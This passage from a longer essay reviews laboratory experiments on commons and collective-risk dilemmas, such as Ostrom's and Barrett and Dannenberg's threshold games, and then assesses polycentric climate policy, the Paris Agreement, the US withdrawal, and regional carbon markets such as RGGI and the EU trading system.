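Ostrom's 1999 summary gives lower figures for some arrangements, including −3 per cent without talk and 62 per cent with repeated talk, but the arrangements rank in the same order.

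Talk alone more than tripled the gain. Players worked out the best total investment, divided it among themselves, and complained when the group exceeded it. They did not know who had cheated, but a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" often got the culprit to keep to the agreement again. Working out the best total seems to have been the least important part. In a 1995 experiment that Ostrom describes, Moir simply told the players which joint strategy would earn the most, and their behaviour changed for only one round.

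Imposed fines without talk left people worse off than no fines at all. Players mostly fined the heaviest users, but some who were fined took revenge on light users they suspected of fining them. Later experiments had similar results. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (2016), Cason and Gangadharan found that punishment by fellow players did not raise cooperation or yields when returns varied with use in a similarly uneven way. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes an experiment by Ostrom and others in which players steered figures around a screen to collect tokens. Talking helped more than penalties there too.

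The result for self-chosen fines is the most striking, but only six groups had the option. Four of them adopted an agreement with fines, and their members broke it 4 per cent of the time. In the other two groups the rate was 42 per cent, and they made 56 per cent of the possible gain. Groups that can agree on fines may be more cooperative to begin with, so the fines probably account for only part of the difference.

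Promises alone achieved a good deal in these groups, so Hobbes was wrong about them. But when players fined one another, a computer reported every investment accurately and collected every fine, and nobody could hide, refuse to pay or leave. Herders would have to pay for such monitoring and enforcement.

Promises also worked less well when players could do more damage. When groups could talk before every round, those with 10 tokens per player earned 99 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 73 per cent for those with 25 tokens per player. Ostrom compared the first to farmers cutting a forest with handsaws and the second to farmers with chainsaws. Farmers with chainsaws can make the same agreement, but each gains more by breaking it.

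### When overuse can end the game

In these experiments the commons was fully restored at the start of every round. In Walker and Gardner's (1992) *Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources*, players could destroy the commons by using it, and the more the group took, the higher the chance of destruction. Destruction ended the game, so the players lost whatever they might still have earned.

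In one version of the game, self-interested play carried a substantial risk of destruction. Groups destroyed the commons in every session, usually quickly. A second version had a safe zone, where use was low enough to carry no risk. A group that stayed inside it would have earned close to the maximum, and a player who expected the others to stay inside had no reason to leave. Groups still failed to settle there. *Communication in a Common Pool Resource Environment with Probalistic Destruction*, which describes the earlier experiments, reports rapid destruction and low earnings even with the safe zone.

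Small risks add up when people take them repeatedly. If a group's normal level of use carries a 20 per cent chance of destroying the commons in each round, about half of such groups would lose it within three rounds, and only about one in nine would still have it after ten. People in the ordinary commons found the limit by exceeding it and then cutting back. This way of learning is especially dangerous when the commons can vanish, because the group may never get the chance to cut back.

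Walker and Gardner's players could stay in the safe zone only if all eight held back, but they could not talk, so none could promise the others to do so. The experiment shows that fear of collapse did not substitute for an agreement, but it leaves open whether people who can negotiate would fail too.

### Paying to avert a disaster

People sometimes have to pay for protection rather than limit what they take. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues studied this problem in groups of six students in "The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change". Each student received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account held at least €120 at the end, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, everyone risked losing what they had left, with a probability of 90 per cent in some groups, 50 per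 cent in others and 10 per cent in the rest.

A fair share was €20, so if a group split the cost evenly, each member was sure to keep €20. If nobody paid, each member had a chance of keeping €40, which was worth €4 on average at a 90 per cent risk of losing it, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent.

Five of the ten groups that faced the 90 per cent risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, doing nothing paid better on average, so the failures there are not evidence that people cannot cooperate. They show that a group may rationally accept a small risk of disaster if it counts only money. A real catastrophe could kill people or destroy a whole society, which would make a 10 per cent risk much harder to justify.

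The failures at 90 per cent are more worrying. Paying a fair share was worth five times as much as doing nothing, yet half the groups missed the target, most of them narrowly. A group that collects €115 has paid nearly the whole cost of protection but is no safer than one that collects nothing.

### Why a known threshold discourages free riding

Unlike Milinski's students, who knew exactly how much they had to collect, governments that want to avoid a climate tipping point usually do not know exactly how much is needed. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much this uncertainty matters. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in Germany, put them in groups of ten, and did not mention the climate.

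Each player could buy up to 10 cheap chips at 10 cents each and up to 10 expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip earned each of the ten players 5 cents, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few chips (fewer than 150 in the simplest version), each player lost €15.

Without the €15 loss, this would be an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. A cheap chip earns the group 50 cents but returns only 5 cents to the player who paid 10 cents for it, so self-interested players would buy none. An expensive chip costs more than it earns the whole group, so nobody should want one.

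The known threshold can make free riding unprofitable. A fair share is 15 chips, 10 cheap and 5 expensive, for €6. Suppose a player expects the other nine to buy their shares, 135 chips in all. If he buys none, he saves €6 but gives up 75 cents of return on his own chips, which leaves him €5.25 ahead. But the group then misses the threshold, which costs him €15, so he ends up €9.75 worse off than if he had bought his share.

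But if he expects the others to buy nothing, he cannot reach 150 alone and should buy nothing either. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one in which everyone contributes and one in which nobody does. All ten players prefer the first, so their problem is coordination. Each needs to be confident that the others will contribute, and promises can provide that confidence because nobody gains by breaking them. But if missing the threshold cost each player less than €5.25, free riding would pay even with the threshold known.

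If the threshold is instead equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to a player who stands to lose €15. With the usual 5 cents, a chip that costs €1 is worth 20 cents to its buyer. It is worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group should buy all 200 chips, but each player would rather leave the expensive ones to the others. A self-interested player has no reason to buy the cheap ones either, because they alone can bring the total only to 100, where disaster is still certain. Players again have an incentive to free ride, although the loss is as large as before.

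Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding. The experiment had four versions, each with ten groups. In two versions, the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20. The table gives averages per group.

| What the players knew | Proposed target | Chips pledged | Chips bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
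| Both the threshold and the loss | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The threshold but not the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The loss but not the threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players proposed and promised larger purchases when the threshold was unknown than when it was known, but they bought about half as many chips. Sixteen of the twenty groups bought too few to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe. The other four still faced a risk of at least 80 per cent, and catastrophe struck all of them.

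Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, probably because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was well above what a free rider could save. People can cooperate without knowing exactly how bad a disaster would be, as long as they are sure it would be bad enough and know what they must do to avoid it.

When players knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Both groups that failed did so because one member bought far fewer than promised. A known threshold makes every share necessary, which gives everyone a reason to contribute. It also means that one reckless or mistaken person can bring disaster on a group even if the other nine members keep their word.

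### How precise a warning must be

Better science can narrow the uncertainty about the threshold, and the same payoffs show how much narrowing is needed. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range w chips wide, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by 1/w. A chip costs €1 and is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer, so self-interest favours buying it only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips.

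In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg tested several ranges for the threshold, all centred on 150. No group avoided disaster when the range was 100 to 200, 135 to 165 or 140 to 160. Four groups in ten avoided it when the range was 145 to 155, and eight in ten did when they knew the threshold exactly. Cooperation returned at about the width expected from the arithmetic, but only partly.

Each of those groups played a single round with a fixed level of uncertainty. A warning about a real danger would reach people who had already spent years deciding how much to do. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) therefore adapted Milinski's ten-round game in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which also describes the 2014 results. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia in groups of six. Each person started with $40, and a group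 that missed the threshold lost 90 per cent of whatever its members had left. Everyone could see what the others had proposed, pledged and paid.

Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, without warning, some of these groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. To compare all the groups, the researchers counted how many had collected at least $120.

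| Information about the threshold | Average collected | Groups that collected at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 9 of 10 |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | $109 | 4 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | $124 | 7 of 10 |

The vaguer warning made little difference. The more precise one clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups in each condition, the rise from three successes to seven could be chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the more precise warning paid the $132, or $22 a person, that would have removed the risk entirely. A group that paid the average of $124 still had about a one-in-three chance of disaster.

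The groups that never got a warning collected $101 in total, close to the $107 that would have been best for the group as a whole and far more than the $11 or so predicted by pure self-interest. With a range that wide, complete safety would have taken every dollar the players had, so even the best joint plan left a 56 per cent chance of disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg's players, by contrast, bought 77 chips when the best plan was 200. Uncertainty can lead people to free ride, but it can also make safety too expensive for people who cooperate well.

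An uncertain threshold still seems better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues note that in earlier experiments people contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced only gradual damage.

### From students to states and firms

These results are discouraging for sudden harm. Promises worked when people knew where the danger began, or when the commons recovered from their mistakes. People often learn where a sudden danger begins only by crossing the line, and an early warning helps only if the danger produces signals that somebody can read precisely. Whether advanced AI has thresholds of this kind is a separate question. In all the disaster experiments, the outcome depended on the group's total, so none tested a danger that one participant could cause alone, although the two groups that one member ruined came close.

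Each group had six to ten players, who had little to lose. Hurlstone's players took home an average of $20, half of it for turning up, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave their players an extra €20 so that nobody would lose their own money. Larger stakes might make people more careful, but they would also raise the reward for cheating. A few leading firms in an industry are closer in number to a laboratory group than the world's governments are. Ostrom thought the groups that couldn't talk roughly resembled large, unorganised sets of users of an international commons. Governments do talk, however, so the experiments with pledges are a better comparison for them.

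Most of the experiments also gave everyone the same money and the same choices. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a version with a known threshold in which the computer made three players pay the maximum for the first three rounds and the other three pay nothing. The three who had paid nothing, and so were richer, then kept paying much less than the others. When players could announce how much they planned to give, far more groups avoided disaster, because the richer players offered to make up the difference and the poorer ones believed them. Unequal parties can therefore cooperate, at least when everyone can see who has paid.

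Outside the laboratory, parties often cannot see whether others are keeping their promises, because states and firms may conceal what they do and no experimenter records it. A student in an experiment also decides for herself, while a government has to persuade a legislature and may lose office before its promise falls due, and a chief executive answers to shareholders. Laboratory experiments therefore probably make promises look more reliable than they are between states or firms.

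But governments can change the game in ways the students could not. Barrett and Dannenberg give two examples. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. If a country would lose more from restricted trade than it would save by free riding, it will want to join if it expects others to. The MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships used technical standards for oil tankers, which became more worthwhile for each country as more countries adopted them. Both treaties turned cooperation into a coordination problem, and countries didn't need to know where a threshold lay to solve it.

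## Ostrom's case for tackling climate change at many levels

The Montreal Protocol made cooperation worthwhile for countries, but governments had to agree on it first. By 2009 they had been negotiating over greenhouse gases for nearly two decades without reaching a fair and enforceable deal that the largest emitters would accept. In her paper for the World Bank that October, Ostrom argued that cities, states, companies and households should not wait for one. She told an interviewer the same year, according to the environmental magazine Ensia, that if people wait "until the big guys make a decision, we are in deep trouble".

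Ostrom began with the theory of free riding, which she had spent her career testing. The theory seems to fit climate change well, since billions of people choose cars, boilers and commutes independently, and no world authority enforces limits on their emissions. Many analysts concluded that only such an authority could make people emit less.

But the theory had been wrong about many villages and laboratory groups. Ostrom thought cooperation was likely under four conditions:

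- Many of the people affected agree that they need to change and see the outcome as a shared responsibility.
- They get reliable and frequent information about the problem.
- They know who else has agreed to act, and that somebody is checking.
- At least some of them talk to one another.

She added that governments also need willing citizens, because enforcing a rule costs far less when people think it is fair and believe others follow it.

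Ostrom acknowledged that a village meets these conditions much more easily than the whole world does. Törbel's success in limiting its cows is therefore weak evidence that nearly seven billion people could limit their emissions. She then argued that the global problem contains many smaller ones.

### Benefits at every scale

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. In *Nested externalities and polycentric institutions* (2010), Ostrom called externalities nested when a decision in one unit, such as a household, creates costs or benefits for units at other scales. If commuters switch from cars to bicycles, they get healthier, their city has cleaner air, and the planet warms very slightly less. Commuters and city officials therefore have reasons to act even if they don't care about the climate.

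Some of these local gains are large. Ostrom cited an estimate that families could cut their emissions and energy use by about 30 per cent through better insulation and more efficient cars. She also cited a study of 51 American metropolitan areas, where fine-particle pollution fell by a third between 1979 and 2000. The researchers credited the cleaner air with adding a third of a year to average life expectancy. But cleaning up particles lowered greenhouse gas emissions only in some cases, and Ostrom noted in her 2010 paper that the federal Clean Air Act had supported local governments' efforts.

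Solar panels and efficiency improvements typically cost between $4,000 and $20,000, and a household may not have the cash even when they would save it money in the long run. Berkeley, California, tackled this with a loan scheme. The city checks a contractor's estimate and pays for the work, and the owner repays it over 20 years through an extra property tax. If the owner sells the building, the buyer takes over the payments. When the scheme opened in November 2008, people applied for all of the $1.5 million available within ten minutes. Earlier that year, Colorado had passed a law allowing its municipalities to offer similar loans.

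The rush shows that some owners wanted to cut their energy use and lacked only the financing. It doesn't measure how much carbon they saved, and at those prices the money would have covered only about 75 to 375 buildings.

### Trust and the neighbours' energy bills

Ostrom also thought people would find it hard to trust a purely global policy, because citizens and firms would have to believe that others halfway around the world were making the same sacrifices. People who suspect they are the only ones making sacrifices look for ways to appear to comply without doing so. In a town, people can see what their friends and colleagues do and ask them about it. Her forest research had persuaded her that trust also depends on someone monitoring compliance.

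Ostrom's example of monitoring in a modern city came from Sacramento, California. In April 2008 the public electricity company began sending 35,000 randomly chosen customers statements that compared their energy use with that of 100 neighbours in homes of similar size with the same heating fuel, and with that of 20 especially efficient neighbours. Customers who did well got one smiley face, and the best got two. After six months, customers who received the comparisons had cut their energy use by 2 per cent more than those who received ordinary statements.

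Because the company chose the customers at random, this is better evidence than most of her examples. It shows that people respond to information about their neighbours. But nobody in Sacramento had agreed on a limit or faced a penalty for exceeding it, so the experiment did not test the mutual commitment that sustained the commons in Valencia. A 2 per cent saving is also far smaller than the cuts a stable climate requires.

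### Learning from many policies

Nobody knew in 2009 which combination of policies would cut emissions most effectively. Ostrom thought mistakes were inevitable at every scale, and that "without trial and error, learning cannot occur". If many governments try different policies and measure the results, they can copy what works. In 2005, for example, 18 large cities sent representatives to London, where they studied the city's charge on cars entering the centre. Daniel Cole, a law professor at Indiana University, reports in *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy* (2015) that Stockholm and Milan later introduced similar charges. New York's mayor proposed one too, but the state legislature blocked it.

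Ostrom did not think larger authorities were necessarily wiser. In the late 1980s, fishers in Newfoundland warned that the cod stock was about to collapse. The Canadian government trusted its own model, which scientists later found to be flawed, and the stock collapsed in 1992.

Her most expensive example came from the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, which let industrialised countries pay for emission cuts in developing countries and count them towards their own targets. Refrigerant manufacturers could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. The credits became so valuable that manufacturers began producing the gas to destroy it. Buyers paid more than €4.7 billion for abatement that should have cost about €100 million.

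These cases show that a large authority can make large mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that small authorities would do better. A town can also design a bad subsidy, and a better-designed global scheme could have paid the manufacturers closer to what the abatement cost. Ostrom wrote that both good policies and disasters had occurred at every scale.

Finally, Ostrom thought that an effective, efficient and fair global system was very unlikely to start soon, and that emissions would keep rising while people waited for one. Smaller efforts would achieve at least some cuts, and in her 2010 paper she added that they could prompt national governments and international bodies to act.

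### The weaknesses she conceded

Ostrom named four problems with acting below the global level. The first was leakage, which happens when a restricted activity moves to a place without the restriction. A European chemical firm might move its factory to a country without carbon limits and add emissions by shipping its products back. Leakage can also happen through prices. If one country protects its forests, timber becomes scarcer and more expensive, which gives landowners elsewhere a reason to cut down theirs.

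When policies are inconsistent, a newly invented cleaner technology may meet the rules in only a few places, which together are too small a market to repay the firm's investment. Free riding was already widespread, since many governments and companies were increasing their emissions without any policy to limit them. Ostrom thought the arguments over who had caused climate change were legitimate, but that some parties could use them as an excuse to do nothing.

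Her fourth concern was poor certification. Schemes that reward people for cutting emissions need experts to check that the cuts are real. In a study of 93 randomly chosen Clean Development Mechanism projects, most of the consultants who checked the cuts lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked and spent only a few hours on each case. This problem affects global schemes as much as local ones.

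Ostrom wrote in 2009 that she did not mean to challenge the need for global policies, and she was firmer about this in her 2010 paper. There she called a global regime "a necessity", because countries with low emissions would probably emit much more in future, and countries outside an agreement could undermine those inside it. She concluded that global policies were necessary but not sufficient. Her climate argument is therefore more modest than some of her admirers suggest. She saw local action as a start and a supplement, and never claimed that cities could replace a treaty between states, which would itself fall well short of a world government.

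### Do local benefits pay for deep cuts?

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, had already made a strong case against relying on local action. American states were passing their own climate laws at the time, and Wiener (2007) pointed out in *Think Globally, Act Globally* that greenhouse gases mix throughout the atmosphere, so a state that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and receives almost none of the climate benefit. He cited a 1996 study by the economists William Nordhaus and Zili Yang, who estimated that countries acting alone would make only 4 per cent of the cuts they would find worthwhile if they all cooperated.

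He also thought leakage could cancel much of what the states achieved. When one country burns less fuel, the world price falls and others burn more. Some countries may also relax their own efforts because others are already reducing the danger. Studies from the 1990s of emissions limits in Europe or the industrialised countries put leakage at 4 per cent to more than 100 per cent of the original cut. Leakage above 100 per cent means the policy raises global emissions. This can happen even when one country burns two units less fuel and another burns only one unit more, if the second country's fuel releases more than twice as much greenhouse gas per unit.

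American states are especially exposed to leakage because they share electricity grids. Ten north-eastern and mid-Atlantic states eventually joined the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which limits carbon dioxide from power stations. Early modelling suggested that leakage could offset 60 to 90 per cent of its cuts, as power stations in nearby states sold more electricity to its members. *Local Solutions to Global Problems* describes how suppliers can get around local rules without moving production. If a state tells its residents to buy only clean electricity, existing clean power stations can sell to them while the dirty ones sell to everyone else.

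Wiener's most damaging point was that leakage can make a later treaty harder to reach. A country that has taken in other countries' polluting industries has more to lose by accepting emissions limits. If so, acting early in a few places could obstruct the global agreement that Ostrom hoped it would encourage.

But he accepted that state laws could help in three ways. They might lead to cheaper clean technology, and in one model its spread to other countries could more than make up for leakage. Governments could learn from the different designs. And conflicting state laws might push companies to lobby for a single national law, so the inconsistency that worried Ostrom could be useful.

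The size of the gap determines whether other local benefits can fill it. The Ink's *The case for climate unilateralism* gives conventional figures for the United States. Cutting a ton of carbon emissions under the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that subsidised clean energy, costs Americans about $80. It prevents about $200 in climate damage worldwide, but only $40 of that damage would have fallen on Americans. Cleaner air, lower fuel bills and other benefits at home would have to be worth another $40 a ton for the cut to pay for itself. A state that suffered a tenth of the national damage would avoid only $4 in climate damage and would need $76 in other benefits.

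Insulating a draughty house may easily meet that standard, but costs usually rise once people have taken the cheapest measures. *A Response to Thinking Globally* refers to evidence that at least some local climate policies impose no significant costs on the places that adopt them. This helps explain why places adopt them, but also suggests that local governments may be choosing the cheapest cuts.

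Newer estimates of climate damage are much more favourable to acting alone, at least for the largest economies. *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay for Itself?* (Bilal and Känzig, 2025) bases its estimates on how economies respond to changes in global temperature, whereas conventional estimates use local temperatures. It puts the domestic damage from each ton emitted at $226 for the United States and $216 for the European Union. At those values, either could cut its emissions by more than 80 per cent alone and come out ahead, even before counting the benefits of cleaner air.

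If the new figures are right, free riding is a much smaller obstacle among the largest emitters than Wiener feared. The state in the example would still gain only about $23 a ton, well below the $80 cost. The figures therefore give more support to the idea that large economies should go first than to the idea that cities and states can make deep cuts on their own.

### One planet to experiment on

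Ten years before the World Bank paper, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999) had set out the difficulties of global commons in *Revisiting the Commons*, published in *Science*, the same journal as Hardin's essay. They first gave further evidence against a single solution for everyone, describing a satellite image of grassland shared by Russia, China and Mongolia. About three-quarters of the Russian pasture had deteriorated under state collectives, and more than a third of the Chinese pasture had deteriorated under collectives and later private plots. In Mongolia, where herders still moved their animals between shared seasonal pastures, a tenth had deteriorated.

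They then gave six reasons why lessons from local commons might not carry over to the planet:

1. Billions of people are harder to organise than a village.
2. People from different cultures, and from rich and poor countries, may find it hard to see what interests they share.
3. Global resources affect one another, as the climate and biodiversity do.
4. Change is accelerating, so past experience is a poorer guide.
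5. Treaties bind only governments that consent, so any government can hold out for special privileges.
6. People who ruined a local resource could once move elsewhere, but "at the global level there is no place to move".

The fourth and sixth reasons count against trial and error. Ostrom and colleagues argued that experimenting in parallel makes no single community less likely to fail, but makes a disaster across a whole region much less likely. Suppose ten villages each own a forest, and any set of rules has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the forest it governs. If one authority imposes the same rules everywhere, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing all ten forests. If the villages choose independently, they will still lose one forest on average, but the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. A village that fails can then copy its neighbours.

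Now suppose that the villages face a weakest-link problem, like the owners of Hirshleifer's sea wall. Each maintains one section of a dam above them, with the same 10 per cent chance of a fatal mistake, so the chance that at least one section fails is 65 per cent. A single authority with a 10 per cent chance of getting the whole dam wrong would be much safer. Independent experiments therefore put people in more danger when a single failure can ruin everybody, even though they protect people when failures stay local.

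Climate change is closer to the forests in one respect, because no city can wreck the atmosphere by choosing a bad policy. If Berkeley's loans had failed, the city would have lost some money, the world would have emitted slightly more carbon dioxide, and other cities could have learned from the failure. Governments can therefore experiment with policies, even though they will not get a second chance with the planet's temperature.

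The *Science* article describes the climate as largely able to recover from what people do to it, up to some threshold. Trial and error can work if people find and spread good policies before emissions reach that threshold, but nobody knows exactly where it is. Ostrom told the story of the Newfoundland cod as a warning about remote governments, but it is also an example of people discovering an error through the disaster it caused.

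### The best case for the defence

Ostrom's defenders have tried to explain more fully why many centres might outperform one. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, published in *Sustainability*, lists six advantages: competition among decision-makers, cooperation among them, mutual learning through experiments, resilience, useful results that nobody planned, and a sense of legitimacy that makes citizens willing to help carry out policies. The article compares polycentric systems with national governments that try to direct climate policy from the centre. It is easier to show that polycentric systems outperform such governments than that they outperform a well-designed treaty.

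Competition and learning take time because people have to see results before they can copy them, but resilience is useful sooner. If one government repeals its climate laws after an election, the others can keep theirs, whereas the failure of a single global scheme could stop all efforts at once. However, this resilience doesn't give those who want to act any power over those who don't.

Cole thought Ostrom had never fully explained how a polycentric approach would build trust. He argued that talking makes people more willing to cooperate, and that cooperating earns them a reputation for keeping their word, which makes the next agreement easier. Large climate conferences are bad places to start, because thousands of people attend and negotiators find it hard to compromise in public. Smaller, less public meetings give them more chances to test one another's promises.

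His main example was the working group that the United States and China set up in 2013. The group met regularly, and in November 2014, after nine months of quiet negotiation, the two countries jointly announced promises to limit their emissions. He stressed that these were only pledges, which a new American president could reverse.

The example also brings his position close to that of his opponents. Wiener thought that about ten major parties, including the European Union, China and the United States, could cover the vast majority of emissions, perhaps through several groups of countries. He had never insisted on a treaty with every country. Both men relied on a few powerful governments, and neither thought that towns and households could tackle climate change without them.

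Cole also asked whether trust would grow in time, and answered "probably not quickly enough" to spare the world from having to adapt on a large scale or resort to geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to counteract warming). He still thought the approach offered the best chance of faster progress. This defence is reasonable when delay makes the damage worse but leaves people able to build sea walls, change their crops and keep cutting emissions.

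## What climate action at many levels has achieved since 2009

Two months after Ostrom's World Bank paper appeared, governments met in Copenhagen and failed to agree on a new binding treaty. Six years later in Paris, they adopted an agreement closer to her thinking, in which each government sets its own pledge. Cities, companies and banks also made pledges. Researchers have since compared many of these pledges with what was done, but it is much harder to tell what would have happened without them.

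### How the Paris Agreement works

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 aims to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures, and to try to keep it to 1.5°C. Each government writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and should submit a more ambitious one every five years. It also reports every two years on its emissions and progress, and outside experts review the reports. Every five years, governments jointly assess how close they are to the shared goal.

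Under the Paris Agreement, a government must take steps towards its pledge but has no legal duty to meet it. The committee that deals with governments that fall behind must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The earlier Kyoto Protocol was stricter and gave industrialised countries binding targets, but Canada, which was going to miss its target by a wide margin, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw.

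The Paris Agreement relies instead on governments caring what other governments think of them. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in a later experiment (published in 2016) where players reviewed one another's pledges. The reviews led groups to set higher targets and pledge more, but made little difference to how much they contributed.

Governments have also been late with their targets for 2035, which were due in February 2025. By the end of that September, only 60 parties, which produce 63 per cent of global emissions, had submitted or announced one, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025*. The parties that had not done so faced no penalty.

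### Emissions and projected warming

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges with the cuts needed to meet the temperature goals. The summary of its October 2026 report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tons of carbon dioxide. This is about the same as in 2024, but the figures are too uncertain to show whether emissions have peaked. Growth has slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2016 to 0.8 per cent a year over the past decade.

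Over that decade, 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tons, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion, four times as much. Ostrom had called a global regime necessary partly because she expected increases like these.

The table gives UNEP's central estimates of the cuts needed relative to 2025 levels. The last row describes a path on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

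| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| National pledges, if governments keep them | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Path that probably keeps warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Path that exceeds 1.5°C by as little as possible | 18% | 45% |

UNEP projects that the world will warm by 2.6°C by 2100 if governments keep their pledges and by 2.8°C under current policies, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.3–2.5°C under governments' pledges. UNEP attributes the worse outlook to the American withdrawal from Paris and to revised estimates of past emissions. Climate Action Tracker, in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), separately projects 2.7°C under current policies. It says progress has stalled for five years because some governments' retreats have cancelled out others' advances.

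### The United States leaves, and some of its states stay

The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020 and rejoined in February 2021. In January 2025 it again gave notice that it would leave, effective 27 January 2026 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025). It is also leaving the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which the Paris Agreement was adopted, effective 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). No other country has ever announced that it would leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the decision.

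The second exit will be harder to reverse. Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to bring the country back into both, and American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate would have to vote again.

Ostrom's defenders argue that a system with many centres can survive the loss of one. The American exit tests that claim, with mixed results so far. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds only 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming in 2100. But it also says Canada and New Zealand are rolling back their climate policies at a "staggering" pace. American emissions rose by 133 million tons in 2025, far more than any other country's, as demand for electricity grew and power companies burned more coal.

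The US federal government sent no delegation to the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Volcovici (2026) reports in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* that state governors and members of Congress went anyway and promised that the country would rejoin the Paris Agreement. A minister from the Marshall Islands said there that "state and local decisions can make a major difference". One way to measure that difference is to look at American power stations.

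### A carbon market run by eleven states

The ten founding states of the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative opened their carbon market in 2009. They sell allowances up to a cap, and each power station needs one allowance for every ton of carbon dioxide it emits. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply do so and buy fewer allowances, while those with higher costs buy more. The first cap was well above actual emissions, so allowances cost only about $2 and gave companies little reason to change. The states have since tightened the rules, including by lowering the cap by 45 per cent in 2014. The September 2026 auction cleared at $37.65 and raised over $1 billion for the first time, according to *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion* (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026).

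Membership has depended on elections. New Jersey left at the end of 2011 and returned in 2020. Virginia joined in 2021, left at the end of 2023 and was back by July 2026 (Hafner 2026, *Virginia is back in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative*). Pennsylvania adopted rules for joining in 2022, but lawsuits kept it from taking part and its legislature ended the attempt in 2025. The nine founding states other than New Jersey have stayed throughout, a better record than the United States has in the Paris Agreement.

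Courtin (2026) writes in *States are moving forward to strengthen the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative* that power stations in the member states now emit half as much carbon dioxide as in 2005. Courtin wrote it for the Environmental Defense Fund, which supports the scheme. But the fall is measured from 2005, and the market did not open until 2009. A recession also cut demand for electricity, and fracking made natural gas cheap enough to displace coal even without a cap.

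To separate these causes, Munasib and co-authors used a synthetic control. This method combines places outside a scheme into an artificial region whose emissions matched the real region's before the scheme began, then compares the two regions' emissions afterwards. Their study found that the market reduced emissions from coal but not the power sector's total. Another analysis with the same method, using data up to 2018, put the reduction at about 32 per cent. Estimates can vary so much partly because leakage distorts the comparison. If power stations outside the scheme burn more fuel because of it, the artificial region's emissions rise and the scheme looks more effective than it is.

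*Leakage in regional environmental policy*, a 2018 article that used detailed records of electricity generation and transmission, found that leakage did occur, as coal plants in the member states generated less and gas plants in surrounding regions generated more. This shift cancels only part of the apparent cut in emissions, because a coal plant emits roughly a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a modern gas plant about 0.4 tons. If a gas plant across the border replaces all of a coal plant's output, 40 per cent of the apparent cut is lost. Rough calculations from the market's early years put leakage at a quarter to a third of the apparent cuts, well below the 60 to 90 per cent that modellers had feared.

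### Europe's market works better with a single cap

The European Union's emissions trading system, which opened in 2005, works on the same principle but covers heavy industry and flights within Europe as well as power stations. At first each national government set its own cap, and each had a reason to be generous to its own industries. Together they issued more allowances than companies needed, and in 2007 the price fell almost to zero. Since 2013 a single cap has covered the whole system. A company that emits more than its allowances permit pays a fine of €100 a ton, adjusted for inflation, and still has to make up the shortfall.

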